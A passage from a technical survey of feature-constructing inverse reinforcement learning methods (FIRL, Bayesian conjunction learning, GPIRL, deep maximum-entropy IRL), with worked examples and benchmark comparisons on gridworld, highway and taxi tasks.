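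The second input is a set of demonstrations, recorded as states and actions. The third is a large collection of component features, which are base features with a few discrete values each. For a simulated driver these might be the lane, the speed, and whether a police car is nearby. The designer can list everything that might matter without knowing which items do or how they interact, but any relevant property must be on the list. If a map does not record grass, FIRL cannot build "slope and grass". *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) notes this limitation in earlier methods, which assume that somebody has supplied relevant atomic features.

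FIRL returns a reward function and the features it constructed. Solving the decision process with this reward gives a deterministic, stationary policy, meaning one fixed action for each state. The reward also transfers to any new environment where the component features are defined.

### The quadratic program

The current features divide the states into regions, with each state in exactly one region, so a reward that these features can express has a single value in each region. Let $R$ be a list of rewards, one per state. The matrix $T_{R\to\Phi}$ turns this list into region averages. Its entry for region $\varphi$ and state $s$ is $1/|\varphi|$ if $s$ lies in $\varphi$, where $|\varphi|$ is the number of states in the region, and 0 otherwise. A second matrix, $T_{\Phi\to R}$, copies each average back to the states of its region. The product of the two matrices projects $R$ onto the current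 features, and the objective of the optimisation step is

$$\min_{R,V}\;\big\|R-T_{\Phi\to R}T_{R\to\Phi}R\big\|^2=\min_{R,V}\;\sum_{\varphi}\sum_{s\in\varphi}\big(R(s)-\bar R_\varphi\big)^2 ,$$

where $\bar R_\varphi$ is the average reward in the region. The objective is zero when the reward is constant within every region. A reward that varies inside a region is allowed, at a price, and the places where it varies are the places where the features are too coarse.

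$V$ is a second list of unknowns, with a value for each state. It stands for the total discounted reward from that state onwards. Write $D$ for the demonstrated state-action pairs, $\theta_{sas'}$ for the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, $\gamma$ for the discount factor and $\varepsilon$ for a small positive margin. There are three groups of constraints:

$$V(s)=R(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\theta_{sas'}V(s')\qquad\text{for every }(s,a)\in D,$$

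$$V(s)\ge R(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\theta_{sas'}V(s')+\varepsilon\qquad\text{for the other actions in demonstrated states},$$

$$V(s)\ge R(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\theta_{sas'}V(s')\qquad\text{for all actions in all other states}.$$

The first group bases the value of a demonstrated state on the action the expert took there. The second makes every other action in that state worse by at least $\varepsilon$. The third covers the states the expert never visited. Without it, the program could place a large reward just off the demonstrated route, even though the expert passed it by.

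The constraints are linear and the objective is quadratic, so a standard solver can find the minimum. Multiplying $R$, $V$ and $\varepsilon$ by the same positive number leaves every constraint satisfied, so changing the margin $\varepsilon$ only rescales the reward.

The third group is looser than the usual definition of a value. The true value of a state equals the reward plus the discounted value of the best action, and taking the maximum over actions is not linear. The inequalities allow $V$ to be higher than the true value but never lower. When each move has only one possible outcome, $V$ still equals the true value along a complete demonstration. To see this, substitute the first constraint at each step of the path, which shows that $V$ at the start equals the reward the expert collected. That reward cannot exceed the true value, and $V$ cannot be below the true value, so $V$ must equal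 it. The second group then guarantees that the demonstrated actions are strictly the best ones.

The argument requires a demonstrated action in every state the demonstration reaches, including the last. Suppose three cells lie in a row and a robot drives from the left cell to the right one, where the recording stops. Take $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon=1$ and a reward of zero everywhere. Values of 81, 90 and 100 satisfy every constraint, although all actions are equally good when there is no reward. No reward accounts for the value of 100 at the right cell. If the recording also shows the robot waiting there, the first constraint with zero reward becomes $V=0.9V$ at that cell, so its value must be zero, and the program has to put some reward on the cells to explain the drive.

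Random moves create the same gap. If a demonstrated action leads to a new state 30 per cent of the time, and the recording does not include that outcome, the program can raise the value of the unseen state instead of changing any reward. Levine et al. reported that the demonstrated actions were rarely suboptimal under the learned reward even when moves were very unreliable, so the gap seems to matter less in practice.

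The program also requires every demonstrated action to be optimal under the reward it finds, which limits where it can be used. Unlike MMP, it allows no violations, so if a driver once changes lanes by mistake, the program has to find a reward that makes the lane change the best move. The projection does not prevent this, because rewards can vary within a region, and the fitting step may then build a feature around the mistake.

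The other is size. FIRL suits problems small enough to write out state by state, because its program has two unknowns for every state and a constraint for every state and action. For the overhead map of Crusher's 60-square-kilometre test site, that would mean over 300 million unknowns and, with eight moves per cell, about 1.3 billion constraints.

### The tree step

FIRL's optimisation step produces a reward for each state, and its fitting step summarises these rewards with a regression tree that predicts them from the component features. All states start in one group. FIRL tries each possible test on a component feature and splits the group using the one that most reduces the sum of squared differences between the rewards and their group's average. Each group can then be split again.

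A state reaches a leaf only if it passes every test on the way there, so each leaf is a conjunction of those tests. The leaves become the new features, and each state again falls in exactly one of them.

The quadratic program and the tree both work to reduce the same sum. The program adjusts the rewards while the regions stay fixed, and the tree then redraws the regions to fit those rewards. Only the tree step can raise the sum, because it chooses one split at a time and a small tree may fit worse than the regions it replaces.

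FIRL builds a new tree from the latest reward, so regions can split and merge. If the program had to vary the reward inside a region, a new test can separate the high-reward states from the low-reward ones. Neighbouring regions that ended up with the same reward merge because separating them would not improve the new tree's fit.

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes FIRL's aim as a minimal regression tree whose features make the reward consistent with the demonstrated behaviour. The tree therefore does not have to match every reward. A tree with a leaf for nearly every state would match them all but would not generalize to a new map. One check is to replace the rewards in a leaf with their average, solve the decision process again, and see whether the demonstrated actions are still the best ones. If they are, splitting that leaf further would only copy incidental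 detail from the program's solution.

The loop is finished when the program can explain the demonstrations with a reward that is constant in every region, since the objective is then zero and new features can't improve it. The final reward is the list of leaf averages. To use it on a new map, a program computes the component features of each state, finds its leaf, looks up the reward and plans.

Trees represent some rewards poorly, however. If ten yes-or-no hazards each independently lower the reward by a different amount, a linear reward function needs only ten weights. A tree needs $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ leaves to reproduce this reward exactly, because every combination of hazards has its own total. FIRL is better suited to rewards in which a few properties interact and the rest do not matter.

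### How "slope and grass" becomes a leaf

In the slope-and-grass example, the expert prefers five cells of flat bare ground to one of sloping grass (A), three of flat grass to four of flat bare ground (B), and three of bare slope to four of flat bare ground (C). The designer supplies slope and grass as component features but no feature that combines them. Suppose each choice is a fork with two one-way routes to a goal, the robot can stand still in any cell, and another 16 cells of flat bare ground are on none of the routes. Discounting isn't needed, so $\gamma$ is 1, and $\varepsilon$ is also 1.

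Because the agent can stand still, no reward can be positive. In a demonstrated cell, waiting must be worse than moving on by at least 1, so the cell's reward is at most −1. In any other cell, the reward is at most 0. At the forks, each demonstrated route must also collect at least 1 more reward than its alternative.

FIRL starts with no features, so the projection is zero and the program finds the rewards with the smallest sum of squares that satisfy the constraints. The five demonstrated cells in A can each have a reward of −1, for a total of −5, so the sloping grass must have −6 or less, and the value closest to zero is −6. In B, the three cells of flat grass total −3, so the four cells of flat bare ground must total −4 or less, and −1 each is enough. C works out the same way. The demonstrations don't constrain the 16 cells off the routes, so those cells get zero.

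The tree can begin by splitting on slope or on grass, which reduce the squared error equally. Say it takes slope. Among the sloping cells, the next test separates three cells with a reward of −1 from one with −6, and "slope and grass" is now a leaf. With three leaves, the tree gives these averages:

| Terrain | Cells | Reward, round 1 | Leaf | Leaf average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat bare ground on a route | 13 | −1 | Flat | −0.5 |
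| Flat bare ground off the routes | 16 | 0 | Flat | −0.5 |
| Flat grass | 3 | −1 | Flat | −0.5 |
| Bare slope | 3 | −1 | Slope, no grass | −1 |
| Sloping grass | 1 | −6 | Slope and grass | −6 |

These averages are not yet a good reward, because the planner would make the wrong choice in C. The expert's three cells of bare slope total −3 there, but the four cells of flat bare ground now total only −2. The 16 cells off the routes caused the error by raising the average for flat ground. No split on slope or grass could separate them from the other flat bare cells, which have identical features.

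The second round fixes this because flat ground is now a feature, so the objective penalizes any difference in reward between flat cells on the routes and those off them. The program can bring the objective to zero by giving −1 to flat ground and bare slope and −6 to sloping grass, and these rewards satisfy every constraint. Cells that the expert never crossed now get their reward from similar cells. A tree fitted to these rewards needs all three leaves, since a single split on slope would give every sloping cell the average of −2.25 and the planner would get A wrong.

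LEARCH's three-leaf tree had grouped bare slope with sloping grass. FIRL avoids this because its program had already computed the penalty needed on the one cell of sloping grass, and the tree could easily separate a cell at −6 from cells at −1.

The second round also shows that the objective does not determine a unique reward. A reward of −60 for sloping grass would still give an objective of zero, because the reward would be constant within each region. The three choices require only that the reward for sloping grass be at most −6. On a new map, a robot with a reward of −6 would cross up to five extra cells of flat bare ground to avoid sloping grass, while a robot with a reward of −60 would cross up to 59.

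### How a distractor feature can get in

Suppose the designer also supplies "shade", which has no bearing on the expert's reward. Take the 20 cells on the routes and their first-round rewards. If a test puts the sloping grass in a group of $n$ cells whose other members all have −1, the remaining squared error is

$$25\,\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The test on slope gives $n=4$ and an error of 18.75. If shade covers the sloping grass and nine other cells, the test on shade has an error of 22.5, so the tree splits on slope. But if the sloping grass happens to be the only shaded cell, the error for shade is zero, and the tree stops after splitting on shade. A robot following the resulting reward would cross sloping grass in the sun.

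A method that knows only these 20 cells cannot find this out. FIRL fits its tree to every state, so further shaded cells elsewhere on the map make the coincidence less likely to survive. If 16 shaded cells off the routes have a first-round reward of zero, a group containing them and the sloping grass has an error of about 34, and slope again gives the better fit. However, the program gave those cells zero because nothing required another value, not because the demonstrations showed that shade is harmless. FIRL therefore resists distractors partly through evidence and partly through its tendency to leave rewards unchanged.

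### Gridworlds and new environments

Levine et al. first tested FIRL on a gridworld modelled on one of Abbeel and Ng's. Its cells form square blocks, and all the cells in a block have the same randomly chosen reward. FIRL's component features were yes-or-no tests on a cell's row and column, which a tree can combine to mark out any rectangle, but FIRL was not told where the blocks were. The linear methods, MMP and Abbeel and Ng's, had either the correct blocks as features or a separate feature for each cell. FIRL performed about as well as the linear methods did with the correct blocks. This is a fair check that the tree step can recover regions, but the setting has no irrelevant features and its regions are easy for a tree to describe.

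The second test was harder and closer to the method's purpose. Levine et al. scattered coloured objects over a grid and used component features that record whether an object of a given colour, or a wall, is within a given distance. The expert's reward depended on only some of the colours, and the rest were distractors. They learned a reward on one grid and then used it on other randomly generated grids with the objects in different places. FIRL still predicted the expert's behaviour there, and adding more irrelevant colours reduced its performance only slightly. Linear MMP, with the same component features, did much worse. A reward tied to particular cells would not transfer to a new grid, so the result supports the claim that conjunctions of component features are portable. As in the gridworld test, a computer generated the expert's behaviour by solving the decision process, so the demonstrations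 met FIRL's assumption of a perfect expert.

### Lawful and outlaw drivers

The highway test used a driving simulator with several lanes, four speeds and police cars among the traffic. Its two simulated experts both liked to drive fast, but the "lawful" driver kept its speed down in the right lane and the "outlaw" kept its speed down near police cars. The reward for speed therefore depends on the lane or on nearby police cars, which a linear reward cannot express. Most of the component features were irrelevant to both rules.

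Levine et al. compared FIRL with linear MMP and Abbeel and Ng's method in the paper, and later added MMPBoost on a project page. They ran MMPBoost for eight rounds with trees of depth 5, having tried a variety of settings and judged these results representative. They also built two versions of MMPBoost that start with one feature instead of all of them, although the trees may use any feature. Version S starts with the indicator for speed 1, and version L with the indicator for the middle lane. Both ran for 16 rounds because they started with fewer features.

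The first measure in the table is the percentage of actions a method predicted wrongly. The second is the distance between the feature totals of the learned driving and the expert's.

| Method | Lawful: wrong actions | Lawful: distance | Lawful: average speed | Outlaw: wrong actions | Outlaw: distance | Outlaw: average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.410 | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.375 |
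| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 | 24.2% | 0.027 | 2.376 |
| MMPBoost S | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 | 24.8% | 0.073 | 2.538 |
| MMPBoost L | 25.6% | 0.086 | 1.503 | 25.6% | 0.067 | 1.795 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 | 26.7% | 0.090 | 1.056 |
| Linear MMP | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 | 27.2% | 0.096 | 1.056 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 | 39.3% | 0.164 | 1.055 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 | 41.4% | 0.184 | 1.053 |

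FIRL had the lowest error on both measures for both drivers, but its lead was much larger on feature totals than on actions. It got more than a fifth of the actions wrong, about four percentage points fewer than linear MMP for the lawful driver and three for the outlaw. Even the random baseline got more than half right. Linear MMP's feature totals were more than four times as far from the expert's as FIRL's were for the lawful driver, and about three and a half times as far for the outlaw.

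The distance is a better measure of how the car drives, because it counts the situations that the car actually gets into. With linear MMP and plain MMPBoost, the car drove a short way and then slowed to speed 1 for good, so its average speed was about 1.06. A car that slow can still match many of the expert's individual actions. FIRL's average speeds were within 5 per cent of the experts' for both drivers.

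Boosting made almost no difference to MMP in this test. Boosted MMP did slightly worse than linear MMP for the lawful driver and slightly better for the outlaw, and the table has no error bars, so these small differences may be noise.

Levine et al. gave version S of MMPBoost speed 1 as its starting feature because the other methods violated it most often, so they expected this version to do best. FIRL got no such hint about the expert. Version S came within about a point of FIRL on wrong actions, and its average speed for the lawful driver was identical to the expert's. But the videos showed that the lawful version sometimes sped in the right lane and the outlaw version often sped near police cars. Version S had learned to go fast but not when to slow down, which was the main thing the two drivers were meant to test. Version L, which had a less helpful starting feature, drove at speed 4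 in the right lane when trained on the lawful driver and at speeds 3 and 4 near police when trained on the outlaw. Its lawful version also slowed to speed 1 permanently after a while.

### Two paths or the whole state space

Levine et al. think MMPBoost performed worse because it doesn't select features and its classifiers rely on two paths at a time. FIRL's optimisation step covers all states, so it can account for a feature's effect across all of them together.

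The first reason holds for plain MMPBoost, which starts by giving every supplied feature a weight. The modified versions start with a single feature, but removing the distractors at the outset was not enough. Distractors can still enter through the trees. A tree of depth 5 makes up to 31 tests, so 16 trees can make nearly 500, each chosen to separate the states on a handful of paths. With so many tests and so little data, some irrelevant tests will separate the paths by luck.

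The second reason is plausible, but "two paths" understates the information MMPBoost uses, because its planner searches all the states each time it looks for the best path. If a new feature gave a distant part of the road too much reward, the planner would choose a path there, and the next classifier would train on that mistake. MMPBoost therefore gets information about the rest of the state space, but only one path at a time and only after a mistake. FIRL's constraints rule out all such mistakes together before it builds the next tree. Eight or 16 rounds may have been too few for MMPBoost to find them one by one, though Levine et al. say they tried other settings.

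FIRL and MMPBoost differ in several ways, so the comparison cannot show which difference matters. FIRL requires every demonstrated action to be optimal, uses its tree to predict reward, and discards its old features each round. MMPBoost allows violations of optimality, uses its trees to predict which path a state belongs to, and keeps all its features. Training MMPBoost's classifiers on many near-optimal paths would have tested the explanation directly. Levine et al. called for a more thorough theoretical comparison of the two algorithms.

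They also ran the test themselves, on their own simulator, with experts who made no mistakes and whose rules were conjunctions of the supplied component features, the kind of reward FIRL builds. Perfect experts and rules of this form both favour FIRL over a method designed for human drivers on real terrain. The boosted method they tested was MMPBoost, not the newer LEARCH. A mostly linear LEARCH cost with a few trees might have overfitted less, or it might equally have failed in the same way, because its linear part also gives every distractor a weight.

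## Bayesian and Gaussian-process versions, and tests on shared benchmarks

FIRL requires every demonstrated action to be optimal, limits its conjunctions through the size of its tree, and returns a single reward. Two later methods made these parts probabilistic. In 2011 FIRL's team replaced the tree with a Gaussian process, a smooth random function. In 2013 Choi and Kim kept FIRL's conjunctions and put a probability distribution over them. Researchers tested all three methods on the same small simulated worlds and later used those worlds to test neural-network rewards.

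### A prior over conjunctions

Choi and Kim start from $M$ yes-or-no component features that a designer supplies. They assume that a state's reward is the sum of the weights of all the conjunctions of these features that are true in that state. Several conjunctions can be true at once, whereas FIRL's tree puts each state in exactly one leaf. Ten independent hazards would need 1,024 leaves in FIRL but only ten single-feature conjunctions in Choi and Kim's model.

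Three sets of binary variables describe the conjunctions. $Z_{mk}$ is 1 if feature $m$ appears in conjunction $k$. $U_{mk}$ is 1 if the feature appears unchanged and 0 if it is negated. $x_m$ is 0 if feature $m$ is switched off in every conjunction. For example, "slope and grass" is a column of $Z$ with ones for slope and grass, where both features have $x_m = 1$ and $U_{mk} = 1$.

A Bayesian method needs a prior, which is a probability for each setting of the switches before it has seen any demonstrations. For $Z$, Choi and Kim use the Indian buffet process, named after customers who choose dishes from an endless buffet. Here the features are the customers and the conjunctions are the dishes:

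- The first feature joins a random number of conjunctions, with mean $\alpha$.
- Feature $m$ joins each existing conjunction with probability $n/m$, where $n$ is the number of earlier features already in it.
- Feature $m$ then starts some new conjunctions of its own, with mean $\alpha/m$.

The number of conjunctions has no upper limit, and its expected value is $\alpha(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1M)$, or about $4\alpha$ for the 31 features of Choi and Kim's highway test. Each feature joins $\alpha$ conjunctions on average, which gives $31\alpha$ memberships in total, or nearly eight features per conjunction. The process alone would therefore produce long conjunctions, but the switches $x_m$ shorten them by removing some features entirely. A second prior setting, $\beta$, controls how many features stay on. A feature in a conjunction is negated with probability $\frac12$.

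### A likelihood that allows mistakes

Choi and Kim took their model of the expert from Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL of 2007. The probability that the expert takes action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\eta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\eta Q^*(s,a')}} ,$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward from taking $a$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $\eta$ says how reliably the expert picks the best action. The likelihood of a set of demonstrations is the product of these probabilities.

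Suppose $\eta=1$ and a driver comes to a fork where one route is worth 1 more than the other. The driver takes the better route with probability 0.73, or 0.95 if the gap is 3. If we watch the driver take the left route nine times out of ten, the most likely gap is $\ln 9\approx2.2$ in favour of the left. FIRL would have to assign the two routes equal value, because the driver has demonstrated both.

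### Sampling rewards

Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior, the probability of each set of conjunctions and weights in light of the demonstrations. No formula adds it up over all the possibilities, so Choi and Kim draw samples with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each candidate reward about as often as its posterior probability warrants. One sweep of the walk goes as follows:

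1. For each feature, redraw the switch $x_m$ that turns it on or off.
2. For each feature in each conjunction, redraw whether it is negated.
3. For each conjunction that contains some other feature, redraw whether feature $m$ belongs to it.
4. For each feature, propose a few new conjunctions that contain only that feature, with random signs and weights. Accept them with probability 1 if they make the demonstrations more likely, and otherwise with probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old.
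5. Nudge each weight by a small random amount and accept or reject the change by a similar rule, which also takes the prior on weights into account.

In step 3, the odds that a feature belongs to a conjunction are the likelihood ratio multiplied by $n/(M-n)$, where $n$ is the number of other features in the conjunction. With 31 features and one other in the conjunction, the prior odds are 1 to 30, so a second feature must make the demonstrations more than 30 times as probable before it appears in more than half of the samples. This penalty serves the same purpose as limiting the tree in FIRL.

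The walk takes a lot of computation because changing the reward changes $Q^*$, so almost every step requires solving the whole decision process again. With 31 features and four conjunctions, one sweep can require solving it up to 314 times.

For planning, Choi and Kim average each state's reward over the samples, since the posterior mean has the smallest expected squared error. To show people what the method learned, they pick the one sample with the highest posterior probability, because lists of conjunctions with different lengths have no sensible average. The rewards given by the displayed list therefore differ slightly from those used for planning. The designer no longer sets a tree size, but still sets $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\eta$ and a prior on the weights.

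### Four conjunctions instead of 21

The first test was objectworld, a 32-by-32 grid with randomly placed coloured objects. The agent can step in four directions or stay, and 30 per cent of its moves go in a random direction. Choi and Kim use 32 component features per colour, each of the form "the nearest object of colour $c$ is less than $j$ cells away". The true reward is 1 for a cell less than three cells from colour 1 and less than two from colour 2, −2 for a cell that meets only the colour 1 condition, and 0 elsewhere. The other colours are distractors.

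The usual score on this benchmark is the expected value difference, which is the true reward the best possible policy would earn minus the true reward the learned policy earns, so zero is perfect. Choi and Kim learned rewards on ten random grids and tested each reward on ten further grids.

With demonstrations from a perfect expert, their method scored better than FIRL and about as well as the Gaussian process. FIRL built 21 features, and Choi and Kim's best sample had four:

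| Weight | Conjunction |
|---|---|
| 8.61 | colour 1 within 3, colour 2 within 2 |
| −11.53 | colour 1 within 3, colour 2 not within 2 |
| −7.29 | colour 1 within 3, colour 2 not within 2, colour 3 within 9 |
| 0.51 | colour 3 not within 9 |

The first two lines are the true rule. The last two include the distractor colour 3. A cell near only colour 1 gets a reward of −18.82 if an object of colour 3 is within nine cells and −11.02 if not, although colour 3 does not affect the expert's reward. The list is short enough for a person to spot this, which would be much harder with 21 features.

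When the expert took a random action 20 per cent of the time, Choi and Kim's method outperformed both of the other methods. They conjecture that their likelihood is robust to noise, but the Gaussian-process method also has a likelihood that allows for mistakes by the expert, and they did not test the two likelihoods separately.

### Predicting taxi routes

For the taxi test, Choi and Kim took 500 real trips by 10 San Francisco taxis from GPS traces, 1,137 miles in all, and matched them to a map of 20,531 road segments. Each trip had its own destination, but all trips shared one reward. The component features described the road (type, speed limit, number of lanes, one-way or not) and the angle of each turn. Because each trip is a separate decision process, FIRL and the Gaussian process could not easily be adapted, so Choi and Kim compared their method with simpler ones. The table gives average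 accuracy over five-fold cross-validation, with standard errors in brackets.

| Method | Correct turns (%) | Distance on the correct roads (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.06 (0.14) | 32.91 (0.21) |
| Weights set from feature counts | 83.79 (0.21) | 43.42 (0.23) |
| Maximum entropy IRL, linear | 80.27 (0.67) | 42.80 (1.07) |
| Bayesian IRL, linear | 84.97 (0.58) | 46.87 (0.92) |
| Choi and Kim, best sample | 86.22 (0.24) | 48.42 (0.54) |
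| Choi and Kim, posterior mean | 86.28 (0.18) | 48.70 (0.70) |

The conjunctions added 1.3 percentage points on turns and 1.8 on distance over the best linear method. If we treat the standard errors as independent, the gain on turns is about twice its standard error and the gain on distance about 1.6 times, so the distance gain could be due to chance.

The learned features may explain why the gain was small. Six of the nine contain just one component feature, such as "hard left turn", which has the largest penalty (−2.40), or "above 40 mph" (−1.38). The other three combine several, and one of those includes a redundant condition (a highway that is not a secondary street). The drivers' preferences were close to linear in the supplied features, so a linear reward could represent them almost as well. Choi and Kim also found that the drivers preferred primary streets to highways, and attributed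 this to short trips, which averaged 2.27 miles.

### Rewards as smooth functions

In their 2011 method, GPIRL, Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, dropped conjunctions altogether. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution. A kernel gives the covariance of two values, which says how strongly the reward at one point informs us about the reward at another. GPIRL uses

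$$k(x_i,x_j)=\beta\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_k\Lambda_k\,(x_{ik}-x_{jk})^2\Big),$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the base-feature lists of two states, $\beta$ here is the overall variance, and $\Lambda_k$ is a relevance weight for feature $k$. If the weight for shade is zero, two cells that differ only in shade must have the same reward. The larger a weight, the faster the reward can change along that feature. GPIRL learns the relevance weights from the demonstrations, and a penalty on them pushes the weights of distractor features towards zero.

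The method keeps a list of inducing points, which are feature lists whose rewards $u$ it learns directly. The reward of every other state follows from them:

$$r=K_{r,u}\,K_{u,u}^{-1}\,u ,$$

where $K_{u,u}$ holds the covariances among the inducing points and $K_{r,u}$ those between all states and the inducing points. Training looks for the $u$ and the kernel settings that maximise

$$\log P(D\mid r)\;-\;\tfrac12\,u^\top K_{u,u}^{-1}u\;-\;\tfrac12\log|K_{u,u}|\;+\;\log P(\beta,\Lambda).$$

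The first term measures how well the reward explains the demonstrations $D$. The second falls when rewards differ sharply between points that are similar under the kernel, and the third falls when the kernel is flexible enough to fit almost any reward function.

For the first term, Levine and colleagues use the maximum entropy model, in which the probability of a path grows with the exponential of its total reward. The probability of an action is then $e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$, with $V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. Choi and Kim's likelihood assumes that the expert values each action as if all later choices will be perfect, whereas $V$ in the maximum entropy model allows for later mistakes. Under both models, the expert almost always takes the best action when it is worth much more than the others, and chooses almost at random when the actions are worth about the same.

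Unlike the outputs in ordinary regression, the rewards here are not observed, so the optimiser could shrink $u$ and all the relevance weights towards zero together, making the third term grow without limit. Levine and colleagues prevent this by treating the positions of the inducing points as slightly noisy and adding a prior against points that duplicate each other.

### Smooth kernels and hard conjunctions

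Suppose that a robot has learned rewards $r_0$ for flat bare ground, $r_g$ for flat grass and $r_s$ for bare slope, but has never met sloping grass. If slope and grass have the same relevance weight $\Lambda$ and we write $\rho=e^{-\Lambda/2}$, the Gaussian process predicts

$$\rho\,(r_g+r_s)-\rho^2 r_0 .$$

For a small relevance weight, $\rho$ is close to 1 and the prediction is close to $r_g+r_s-r_0$, the value a linear reward would give. With rewards of −1 for bare ground and −2 each for grass alone and slope alone, that is about −3. A smooth kernel therefore makes separate effects roughly additive until the demonstrations provide evidence against this. Once sloping grass is among the inducing points, its reward can take any value, such as −6.

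A Gaussian process suits rewards that change gradually. If the reward drops a little with every cell of distance from a road, a tree needs a separate leaf for each of 32 distances, while a Gaussian process needs a few inducing points.

Conjunctions suit rules with sharp edges, such as "do not speed within two car-lengths of a police car", because a single conjunction can state the whole rule. With a kernel, making the reward at a distance of two almost independent of the reward at three, say with a correlation of 0.1, requires a relevance weight of about 4.6 on distance. The correlation between points two car-lengths apart is then only 0.0001. The reward is uniform over the rest of the road, but the kernel can no longer carry it from one distance to another, so it has to be learned from demonstrations at almost every distance separately.

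Levine and colleagues proposed a fix, a warped kernel that first passes each feature through an S-shaped curve. This makes distances of 10 and 20 nearly identical but keeps distances of two and three distinct. But when the curve is steep, moving its centre barely changes the objective, so training can stall with the centre in the wrong place. They restarted training from several random settings to reduce this risk.

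### Objectworld, highway and human driving

Levine and colleagues introduced objectworld to test GPIRL against FIRL and linear maximum entropy IRL. They also ran MMP, MMPBoost, LEARCH and other margin-based methods, and reported that these did consistently worse than FIRL and linear maximum entropy IRL. FIRL's own highway test had not included a comparison with LEARCH.

In their version of objectworld, each object has an inner and an outer colour, and only two outer colours matter. With 12 colours, the designer supplies 24 distances, or 768 yes-or-no features in the discrete version that FIRL needs. The demonstrations were 4 to 128 eight-step paths from an expert who sometimes made mistakes. With 16 or more paths, GPIRL's policies earned as much as policies optimised for the true reward, and its performance held up as distractor colours were added. FIRL improved with more paths but always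 did worse than GPIRL. It built an overly complex reward under which the expert's mistakes were optimal.

This test favoured GPIRL because the expert's mistakes came from the maximum entropy model, which GPIRL assumes. But noise was not the only cause of FIRL's weakness, since FIRL also trailed in Choi and Kim's tests with perfect experts. They attribute this to its use of one leaf per state.

The highway task had three lanes of slow traffic moving at a constant speed. The driver preferred to go fast but drove at most twice the traffic's speed near police. On the training stretch of road, FIRL and linear maximum entropy IRL did nearly as well as GPIRL with discrete features. On new stretches, GPIRL did much better. The other two methods had learned rewards that reproduced the driving without linking it to police cars. In Choi and Kim's similar test, their method did better than FIRL and slightly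 worse than GPIRL.

Levine and colleagues then replaced the simulated driver with a person, who drove up to 16 demonstrations. GPIRL again came closest to the intended rule and did about as well as with simulated mistakes, which suggests that the maximum entropy model describes human mistakes reasonably well. The person was following a rule the experimenters already knew, so the test shows that GPIRL can recover a known rule from imperfect human driving but gives little evidence about whether it can learn a driver's own preferences.

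FIRL did best with flawless experts and a reward made of a few discrete rules, the conditions it was built for. It did worst when experts made mistakes or when the learned reward had to work on a new map. Levine and colleagues also said they had chosen tasks that were hard for linear rewards, and expected linear methods to match GPIRL wherever the designer already had good features.

### Neural-network rewards

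Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network that computes a state's reward from its features. They kept the maximum entropy model. The gradient for the network's weights $\theta$ is

$$\sum_s\big(\mu_D(s)-\mathbb E[\mu(s)]\big)\,\frac{\partial r(s)}{\partial\theta},$$

where $\mu_D$ counts the expert's visits to each state and $\mathbb E[\mu]$ is the expected number under the current reward. This is the difference in visitation counts that also drives MMP and LEARCH, except that it averages over all paths instead of using only the planner's best one. LEARCH fits a new weak learner to the difference, whereas here backpropagation, the standard way of training networks, passes it straight to the weights.

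On a 32-by-32 objectworld, with 30 per cent random actions in the demonstrations, GPIRL learned a good reward from few demonstrations, and a network with two hidden layers matched it when given more. The published reconstructions used 64 demonstrations. Adding distractor colours reduced the network's performance slightly more than GPIRL's. Wulfmeier and colleagues argued that because robots collect data easily, the network's need for more demonstrations would matter less than the computation required to run it.

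GPIRL builds and inverts the matrix $K_{u,u}$ in every training step, and the computation needed for the inversion grows with the cube of the number of inducing points. Inverting the matrix for all 1,024 states of an objectworld would take about 500 times as much computation as for the 128 states that 16 short paths can visit. Predicting a reward on a new map also takes one kernel evaluation per inducing point for every cell. Complicated rewards need more inducing points, while the computation a neural network needs per state doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. Both methods still have to solve the decision process in every training step, so the network saves computation only in the reward model.

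Wulfmeier and colleagues also built a second benchmark, binaryworld, in which every cell is randomly red or blue. A cell's features are the colours of the cells in its 3-by-3 neighbourhood. The reward is positive if exactly four of them are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. The network did clearly better here than GPIRL, linear maximum entropy IRL and Choi and Kim's method.

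The kernel fails because similar neighbourhoods can have opposite rewards. Recolouring one cell from red to blue can turn the reward from positive to negative, while two neighbourhoods with four blue cells each can have the same reward even if they differ in eight cells. Relevance weights cannot help, because all nine cells matter equally. GPIRL learned the correct reward for some of the patterns in its training data but got the reward wrong for patterns outside it.

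Conjunctions fail because each one describes particular cells, and the reward depends on a count. Wulfmeier and colleagues put the number needed at $2^9=512$. In fact 252 are enough, one for each pattern with four or five blue cells, because the rest have zero reward, but that is still far too many to learn from 128 demonstrations. A network can add up the blue cells first. If $n$ is the count and $[z]_+$ means $z$ when positive and zero otherwise, then

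$$[n-3]_+-3\,[n-4]_++3\,[n-5]_+-[n-6]_+$$

equals 1 at four, −1 at five and 0 at every other count. Four hidden units of the common rectified-linear kind are enough to express the whole reward.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015), Jin, Damianou and colleagues reached a similar result by stacking one Gaussian process on another, so that the first could learn new features for the second. On binaryworld, ordinary GPIRL did satisfactorily on the training map but much worse on new maps, while the stacked version did well on both. Jin and colleagues point out that objectworld had been easier because its good, bad and neutral cells form separate clusters when judged only by their distances to the two colours that matter.

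Wulfmeier and colleagues also removed the distance features from objectworld and gave the network only the objects in each cell, with filters that also covered neighbouring cells. With more demonstrations, its performance approached that of the network given precomputed distances, so on these toy problems extra data could largely make up for the lack of hand-designed features.

### The same benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

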